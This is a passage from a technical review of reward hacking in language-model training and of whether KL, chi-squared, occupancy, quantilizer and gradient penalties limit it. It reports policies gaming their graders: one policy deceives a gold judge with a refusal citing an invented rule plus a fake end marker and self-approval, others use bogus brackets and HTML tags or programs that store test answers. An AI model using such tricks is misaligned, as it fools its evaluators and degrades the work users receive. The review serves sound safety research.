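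Their construction slightly raises the probability of extremely high rewards. To add about 10 to the average reward, a policy can place probability 10/t on responses that score more than t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(10/t) · ln( (10/t) / reference probability of scoring above t )

As t grows, the new policy needs less of this extra probability, but the responses become rarer under the reference policy. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the fall in 10/t. The table compares a heavy tail, with reference probability 1/t³, to a light one, with reference probability e^(−t).

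| Threshold t | Probability given to scores above t | KL with the heavy tail, nats | KL with the light tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the second row, changing only one response in a thousand raises the average reward by at least 10, with a divergence of 0.02 nats. If true utility is light-tailed and errors cause the extreme rewards, the policy's average utility approaches that of the reference policy as the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. At low divergence, "catastrophic" means only that the extra reward brings no extra utility. Pinsker's inequality still limits the loss in decision quality to 0.1 at 0.02 nats.

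The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. In the second row, only one in a trillion responses from the reference policy has a reward above 10,000, so ordinary training would be very unlikely to sample one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that policies other than these low-KL ones also score highly, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

For light-tailed errors, the paper gives a positive result. If the error is independent of true utility and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. One step of the appendix proof assumes the conclusion, but the result can be shown directly when the tails are light enough for the optimal policy to exist at every penalty weight β. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), which is exp(utility/β) times exp(error/β). Because the error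 is independent of utility, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of utility, and the first favours higher utility more strongly as β falls.

Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of utility, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. For example, if errors vary widely among mediocre responses and are absent elsewhere, the highest scores can come mostly from mediocre responses with large positive errors.

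To see which kind of tail occurs in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the results looked light-tailed, but the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score highly. The best example scored only about 1.9 above average, and it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of drift while raising average reward by about 0.02.

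This is evidence that the failure wasn't easy to produce with those two models. However, a sample of 16,000 is too small to measure how often one-in-a-trillion scores occur, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible text. The tests also measured total reward, so they can't separate the error from the rest of the reward, although a heavy-tailed error would usually make the total heavy-tailed too.

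The unbounded gain can't occur with a pass/fail reward, because the average reward is then the acceptance rate, which can't exceed 1 or rise by more than √(KL/2). The theorem for light-tailed errors doesn't apply either, because it requires unbounded utility. With a pass/fail verifier, accepted errors can come to dominate the policy's outputs only if the policy moves a measurable distance, but that distance may be modest. Raising an accepted error's probability from one in a thousand to almost 1 requires a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats, which is within the range Ziegler and colleagues aimed for.

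Clipping a learned judge's scores would also prevent the unbounded gain, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can distort the task when extreme outcomes matter. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### When the reward leaves out part of the task

Errors in a reward can be systematic or frequent, for example when the reward omits some of what people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an agent that can improve some attributes of the world only by giving up others, and whose reward includes only some of the attributes that matter.

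One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is their sum, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, cannot fall below zero, and the system receives a reward only for the first two. If it takes equally from the other two, the results are:

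| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Early optimization helps because small losses in diversity and well-being allow large gains elsewhere. After the midpoint, the losses outweigh each further gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. They also give a condition under which optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Roughly, every sufficiently large change must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

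The theorem does not carry over directly to a verifier that misses errors. It requires a trade-off, but a policy that writes only correct programs earns the maximum reward from a verifier that accepts all correct responses, so maximizing reward doesn't require sacrificing correctness. Decision quality on a scale from 0 to 1 also can't become arbitrarily low, although it can fall to zero. The theorem fits better where qualities compete, such as when a judge rewards detail and the user also wants brevity.

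This model gives some support for limiting optimization. If the reward includes the attributes that currently add the most true utility per unit of resource, and the agent wastes no resources, any sufficiently small improvement in reward also improves true utility. In the example, the first condition holds at the start but fails at the midpoint, where all four attributes add equally to utility. The right stopping distance therefore depends on the value of the attributes that the reward leaves out.

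Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider an agent that must leave unchanged every attribute omitted from the reward. In that case, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a gain in true utility. A KL penalty instead penalizes changes in the probabilities of responses, whether or not they affect an omitted attribute, so a policy can use all the KL divergence it is allowed to make the omitted attributes worse.

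## Would another distance or another reference protect better?

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of a response's rise in probability, so a policy can make a very rare response common with only a modest increase in KL divergence. This is a weakness if the verifier wrongly rewards that response. Researchers have proposed distances that penalize such changes far more heavily, and some have questioned whether it is safe to stay close to the usual reference policy.

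### The cost of making a rare response common

The *chi-squared divergence* uses the ratio of probabilities itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(new ‖ old) = Σ (new(y) − old(y))² / old(y)

This equals the average of new(y)/old(y) over responses drawn from the new policy, minus 1. Suppose the probability of one response rises from 0.001 to 0.1 and the others shrink in proportion:

KL(new ‖ old) = 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.46 − 0.09 = 0.37 nats

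χ²(new ‖ old) = 0.099²/0.001 + 0.099²/0.999 ≈ 9.8

The two scales differ, so the useful comparison is with other moves. Each of these shifts about 0.1 of probability:

| Change in the response's probability | KL, nats | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.399 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.83 | 1,000 |

Making the response a hundred times rarer at the start adds about 0.46 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by about 100.

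A chi-squared limit helps with learned judges that occasionally give enormous scores. In the heavy-tailed example from the previous section, a policy added 10 to its average reward at a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million. Average reward can't rise by more than the square root of the chi-squared divergence times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. A chi-squared limit therefore bounds the gain unless the tail is so heavy that this standard deviation is infinite.

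Changing the distance matters less with a pass/fail verifier. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, so the exact optimum in the three-answer example keeps the hacked share at 25%, as it does with a KL penalty.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Designers usually choose a reward that works for the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* makes this precise by requiring a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimization breaks the correlation and leaves the policy with less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, high average speed correlates with short commutes when cars drive as people do. A policy trained to raise average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on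 the ramps waited indefinitely.

The paper proves that

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

where each σ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. To see why, put both rewards on the same scale. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with it and has standard deviation √(1 − r²). A change of policy can raise the average error by at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², so any larger gain in the proxy must include a gain in true reward.

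In the three-answer example, the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.80. The table applies the theorem to two policies that both raise acceptance from 40% to 60%.

| | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Chi-squared | Guaranteed rise in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 | – |
| Both accepted groups grow in proportion | 45% | 15% | 40% | 0.17 | 9.4 points |
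| Only accepted errors grow | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.47 | 0 points |

The first trained policy is 0.08 nats from the reference. At that distance, Pinsker's inequality still allows correctness to fall by 20 points. The extra information comes from r, which a trainer can estimate only with correctness labels for some of the reference policy's responses. The theorem is therefore consistent with the limits on what verifier feedback alone can guarantee.

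Long responses weaken the bound severely. If each of 1,000 independent tokens has a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the divergence of the whole response is about 21,000, because the ratios multiply, while the KL divergence is only about 5 nats. At that chi-squared divergence, the theorem can't guarantee any improvement in correctness, since acceptance can't rise by enough to outweigh the penalty.

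### Where a policy goes, as well as what it does

For tasks with many steps, the theorem compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later visits. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy that manages a diabetic patient's insulin can stay close to the reference policy's choices at each step while giving slightly less insulin, which saves money, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that nearly every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to give a general lower bound on the change in true reward.

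A policy's occupancy measure has no simple formula, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. The network's output estimates the ratio between the two occupancy measures, which determines the penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). The occupancy columns cover both states and actions.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
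|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

In the glucose simulation, almost all the benefit came from switching to occupancy measures. Chi-squared divergence added little there and made a large difference only for the robot. The language model gives a single response, so penalizing its actions is equivalent to penalizing its occupancy. Its gain from chi-squared divergence was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

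These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward, and a trainer without access to the true reward couldn't identify that strength. Chi-squared penalties on occupancy also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which is more useful in practice.

### Too little data about rare responses

Chi-squared divergence also arises when the judge is unreliable because its training data are limited. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training from a fixed set of human comparisons between pairs of the reference policy's responses. A response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand times seldom appears in these data, so estimates of its quality are poor. They measure the problem with a *coverage coefficient*:

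coverage(policy) = average over the policy's responses of policy(y)/reference(y) = 1 + χ²(policy ‖ reference)

A policy that raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 has a coefficient of 10.8. The higher a policy's coefficient, the more comparisons are needed to learn one that performs as well. Methods with only a KL penalty can need enough data to cover every candidate policy, including very bad ones. The new algorithm, *chi-squared preference optimization*, needs only enough to cover the good policy it is meant to match. It also guarantees a result that is never much worse than the reference policy.

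The algorithm changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β · ln(ratio), where the ratio is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The new method scores it as β · (ratio + ln(ratio)). Suppose the comparisons imply that one response should score 5β more than another whose probability hasn't changed. DPO makes the better response about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the new method makes it only about 4.5 times as likely.

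The guarantee assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward apart from random variation. It covers errors caused by scarce data, but not errors caused by a verifier that accepts the same faulty program every time.

Another method proposed for learned judges (Miao et al., 2025) measures drift in the reward model's latent space, the internal representation from which it computes a score. It penalizes responses whose representations lie far from those of the reference policy's responses. This could catch unusual tricks that show up in the representation, but would do little about an error whose representation resembles that of an ordinary good answer.

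### Training only on successes

Many developers sample responses, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating the successes exactly solves a trust-region problem that limits chi-squared distance from the sampling policy, not from a fixed reference policy. The data determine the size of the limit.

For a single decision, Bayes' rule gives the new policy:

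new(action) = old(action) · success rate of the action / average success rate

The relative gain in success therefore equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, and both equal the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average. So the policy changes little when its actions succeed at similar rates. In one of Russo's examples, a policy chooses equally between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating successes raises the overall success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the better action.

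The limit can be very loose when the choice of answer strongly affects success. In the three-answer example, one round of exact imitation raises acceptance from 40% to 100%, a relative gain of 150%, so the chi-squared divergence is 1.5. The resulting policy gives 75% correct answers and 25% accepted errors. A KL penalty approaches the same policy as β falls to zero.

Russo proves that exact imitation can't lower the success rate, but "success" here means whatever the trainer counts as success. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, correctness on a given prompt can't fall either, because the trainer discards only wrong answers. Ordinary training doesn't have this guarantee, because it only approximates exact imitation and shares parameters across prompts.

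### Limiting the largest increase

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizers* (2016) cap how much more likely any response can become. A quantilizer ranks responses by reward and samples from the top fraction q of the reference policy's distribution. Responses in that fraction become 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, and the rest get probability zero. The probability of any event, and the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm, can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q. With q at 0.1, accepted errors that make up 1% of the reference policy's responses can make up at most 10% of the quantilizer's.

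A quantilizer with q at 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference policy and a chi-squared divergence of 9. Limits of the same size on either divergence allow many more accepted errors:

| Limit | Highest possible rate of accepted errors, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2.3 nats | 64% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 9 | 31% |
| Quantilizer with q at 0.1 | 10% |

The cap applies equally to good responses. If the reference policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, this quantilizer can solve it at most 10% of the time.

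### A reference that only imitates a trusted source

A limit on drift protects only as well as its reference policy does. In language model training, the reference is usually a model trained to predict what people write, so it is only an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to such an imitation while doing things no trusted person would do.

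Suppose a trusted person never takes some harmful action, but the imitator gives that action a 1% probability because it lacks the evidence to rule the action out. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation seems excellent. A policy that takes the action 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.43 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

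The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and favours simple ones. Each extra bit in an explanation's program halves its initial weight. One explanation is that the person will behave as observed until some unprecedented event, then start maximizing the agent's reward. No data from before the event contradicts this explanation. If specifying the switch takes n extra bits, the imitator gives the explanation a weight of roughly 2^(−n). A policy that makes the same switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about n · ln 2 nats.

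For example, if n were 100, the limit would be about 69 nats over the agent's whole life. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats in a single short continuation, so twelve such continuations would exceed the limit. More training data would help very little, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that remains unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

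They find total variation even less suitable as a limit, because a limit of 0.05 would let the policy do something disastrous 5% of the time, even if the imitation were perfect.

The practical evidence is weaker than the theory. In the experiment, a language model trained with a penalty for diverging from the Mixtral-8x7B base model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. The paper describes the result as bad but not catastrophic, and says that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. It suggests using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version is impossible to compute and the paper has no practical approximation to test.

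### Penalizing steep rewards instead of distance

*Gradient regularization* needs no reference policy. It subtracts a penalty based on how steeply the average reward changes with the model's parameters:

objective = average reward − γ · (length of the reward gradient)²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The theoretical argument in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the observation that this penalty steers training towards flat maxima, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. Under the paper's assumptions, similar responses at a flat maximum rarely get very different scores from the judge. If their true rewards are also similar, a large gap between their scores must be an error by the judge. A flatter maximum therefore has fewer errors of this kind.

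The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. It also assumes that true reward changes gradually between similar responses, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one wrong digit can make an answer incorrect. The proof does not rule out maxima that are both flat and wrong.

The argument may explain why reference resets helped. After each reset in a summarization run, the gradient first grew, then shrank once the reward levelled off. The judge's errors on the policy's current responses fell at the same time. With a fixed KL reference, a more trusted judge preferred the summaries of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to the reference summaries 62.2% of the time, and resets raised this rate to 78.1%. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the rate changed only from 82.5% to 82.0%.

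The paper then compares explicit gradient regularization to a KL penalty. The first three rows give win rates against reference answers, and the rest give accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Source of reward | Model parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
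| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules for answer and format | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules for answer and format | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The largest differences came with the language-model judge. Although the judge was given the right answer, an unregularized policy learned to get undeserved high scores by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. Gradient regularization worked best in every row of the results, but the models were small. The team also repeated the whole procedure twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each time with a new starting policy and a new learned reward model. Gradient regularization did clearly better when the reward model was weaker, but reference resets did slightly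 better with the most accurate one. Gradient regularization added little computation overall. In one set-up, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

Moya and colleagues found that gradient regularization did not stop accepted errors from becoming more common in a small problem with eight prompts. Correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses each started with a probability of one third. The same happened with a small neural network. The penalty depends only on the verifier's reward, so if a verifier accepts every response, the gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong.

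The two sets of results may differ because they involve different kinds of error. An odd arrangement of brackets may fool a judge only in a narrow range of cases, which would produce a steep peak in the reward. But a program that stores the test answers passes every time, and so do most small variations on it.

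## Does staying close to the reference help when a learned judge gives the reward?

Staying close to the reference policy should help if a learned judge scores ordinary responses accurately and unusual ones inaccurately. Testing this requires a measure of quality other than the judge's score. Human ratings cost too much to collect throughout a training run, so most experiments use ratings from a stronger model instead.

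### Two judges and a curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced a design that later studies followed. The team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the *gold judge* and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller *proxy judges*, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold judge's comparisons between pairs of the policy's responses. They then optimized policies against a proxy judge and scored the results with the gold judge. This design can't detect errors in the gold judge.

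The team tested reinforcement learning and also *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy judge picks one. One prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy judge picked "A sponge" when n was 10 and a description of a tornado when n was 100. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results from a single prompt are noisy, however. When n was 30,000, the proxy judge picked a pothole, which the gold judge scored above the sponge.

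Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises and then falls as the policy moves away from the reference policy, a pattern called *overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues write d for the square root of KL(policy ‖ reference) and fit two curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The score is zero at the reference policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each set of runs. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). The score falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak for best-of-n, or about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

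The location of the peak depends heavily on the judge. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 0.90 when the divergence is about 20 nats, and returns to zero at about 148 nats. A better judge with b = 0.15 would move the peak to 106 nats and raise it to 1.55. A drift limit of 106 nats would suit the better judge, but with the weaker one it would let the gold score fall to 0.34. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every size of judge, while b fell smoothly as the judges grew.

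The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be exact near the reference policy, because its slope there is infinite. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. With quality measured by GPT-4's preferences, its error was half that of a quadratic curve. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. More comparisons improved gold scores in the original experiments, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for this effect.

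Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy's scores is not enough to explain the decline. If gold scores follow a normal distribution and the proxy adds independent normal noise, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy score suggests. Heavy-tailed errors, discussed earlier, would violate the assumption of normal noise.

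### A penalty that acted like early stopping

A KL penalty discourages the unusual responses that may cause the decline. Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy judge of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy, whatever the penalty strength. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the reference, so it affected quality much as stopping training early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. The team warns that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

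On this evidence, a penalty can keep a policy from going far past the peak, but it doesn't lead to a better policy at the same distance. A trainer could do as well by saving copies of the model during training and choosing the right one. Either method requires knowing where the peak is, which the proxy's score doesn't show.

All these reinforcement learning runs also used a separate control, PPO's limit on each update. Gao and colleagues note that this limit makes distance from the reference policy grow much more slowly. It also seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty against the reference policy, and they could not explain why.

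### A sweep of penalties with newer models

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with newer models. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before answering. It scored each response from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges that predict these scores without reasoning. They then used GRPO to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against these judges.

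Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but every one showed severe reward hacking under the gold judge. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores started to fall later and generally peaked higher. Ordinary tests of the judges gave little warning of the reward hacking. On a fixed set of responses, the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge was about 88, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

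The team then tested KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with this judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy, and found similar reward hacking at all of them. The penalty did worse here than in the earlier result, because it did not even provide the benefit of early stopping.

The paper states that policies earned high rewards from the training judge when the coefficient was larger than 0.01. This is puzzling because a stronger penalty normally makes high reward harder to reach. "Larger" may be a mistake for "smaller". If so, the policies with the strongest penalties did not fully exploit the judge, and their poor gold scores need further explanation.

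The penalties in the sweep may also have been too weak to prevent a great deal of drift. With GRPO's rescaled advantages, a gain of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for about 10 nats of drift over a whole response when the coefficient is 0.1, and about 1,000 nats when it is 0.001. The sweep therefore gives little information about limits of a few tenths of a nat, where Pinsker's inequality starts to offer real protection. It also covered only one judge and one policy.

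### Judges that reason

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then improved through reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions also earned high scores from the gold judge. Those scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then quickly.

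However, the team found that the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to deceive the gold judge. One prompt was to write at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the response was over, followed by a note that the refusal was correct. The gold judge gave this 9 out of 9. The team inspected more than 100 examples, and the policy used the same strategy in all of them. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this strategy didn't help.

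The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Reasoning judges therefore prevented the decline in the gold score but did not prevent reward hacking. This is a problem for every experiment that uses a gold judge, because a policy can raise its gold score by exploiting that judge. The declines in the other runs are more reliable signs of hacking, since a policy that had exploited the gold judge would have scored well.

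The benefit to gold scores also depended on how the judges learned to reason. Without the imitation stage, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge only slightly less (85.1 instead of 85.9), but policies trained with it showed the usual decline in gold score. Giving the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge a list of criteria for each prompt raised its agreement to almost 90, but the gold scores of policies trained with it still declined.

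The main runs with reasoning judges had no KL penalty. The refusal strategy raised the reward only after hundreds of steps and was probably very rare under the reference policy, so a tight limit on drift from that policy might have prevented it. These experiments did not test such a limit.

### Several judges and a small penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, obtained better results with a KL penalty. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their gold judge 7 billion, and their proxy judges up to 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters. With these noisy labels and a single proxy judge, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced performance.

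In the gradient regularization experiments described earlier, a KL penalty also did better than no penalty when a learned judge gave the reward. These findings are compatible with the idea that a penalty works like early stopping, because they come from comparing models at the end of training, when a policy without a penalty may be far past its peak. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance from the reference policy and found that the penalty made no difference to the gold score.

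Coste and colleagues' main proposal was to train five proxy judges on the same data with different random seeds and to combine their scores cautiously. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest of the five scores. *Uncertainty-weighted optimization* uses their mean minus a multiple of their variance. The scores in this table are invented, and the multiple is 0.5:

| Response | Scores from five judges | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
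|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Trick that fools one judge | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Trick that fools every judge | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

A plain average ranks the trick that fools one judge above the good answer, while both cautious scores rank the good answer higher. Without a KL penalty, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, a twentieth of what the single judge needed, prevented it with no notable loss of performance.

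This is the best evidence here that a reference penalty can protect quality with little downside, but it needed the ensemble. The main comparison averaged three runs per method, and the team used the gold judge to choose the best penalty for each method, which an ordinary trainer could not do. The policies also moved far from the reference. Most runs stayed below 150 nats, but a KL limit only guarantees anything about quality at much smaller distances, so the protection may not carry over to other judges.

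No cautious way of combining scores helps with the last row of the table. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce reward hacking but have no effect on some kinds of it, because all the judges make similar errors. Ensembles worked better when the judges started from separately pretrained models than when they differed only in the fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues used the weaker kind of ensemble, in which all five judges started from the same pretrained model.

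Other work has reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring heads on one shared model and reached gold scores similar to those from three full judges. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes averaging the parameters of judges trained under different conditions. However, sharing most of a model may make shared errors more likely.

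### Rubrics

A rubric can include both nearly factual criteria, such as whether a response mentions a particular symptom, and criteria that need judgement. In the studies below, a language model grades all of them, so even the nearly factual ones depend on a learned judge.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models not used in training marked the same responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the weighted share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

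With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. These figures are conservative because a credit counted as wrong only if every panel member agreed that it was.

Many of the errors were simple. About a third occurred when a criterion asked for two things and the response supplied only one. In others, the judge inferred a claim the response never made or accepted an answer on roughly the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training.

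The effect also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

A strong judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original when they compared responses without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The recommendation system likewise improved the attributes in its reward and made the omitted ones worse.

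Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This difference is smallest when the policy has learned to do unprompted what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising until the end. The measure estimates the KL divergence between the current policy with the rubric and the same policy without it, so it does not measure drift from the reference policy or the sampling policy.

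The four main runs used the same training settings except for the judge, so they are good evidence that a better judge reduces reward hacking. They don't test whether a tighter drift limit would also reduce it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added an error to the reward themselves so that it would be easier to isolate. A 27-billion-parameter model scored each response against a rubric, and the policy received a bonus of 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as praise for itself or particular words. The team tested four features on two datasets with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy. Six of the eight runs led to reward hacking, which began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when responses with the feature were also more likely to be good early in training, so ordinary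 learning made the feature more common.

Adding a bonus to the reward could leave the policy worse than it was before training. Training without a bonus raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

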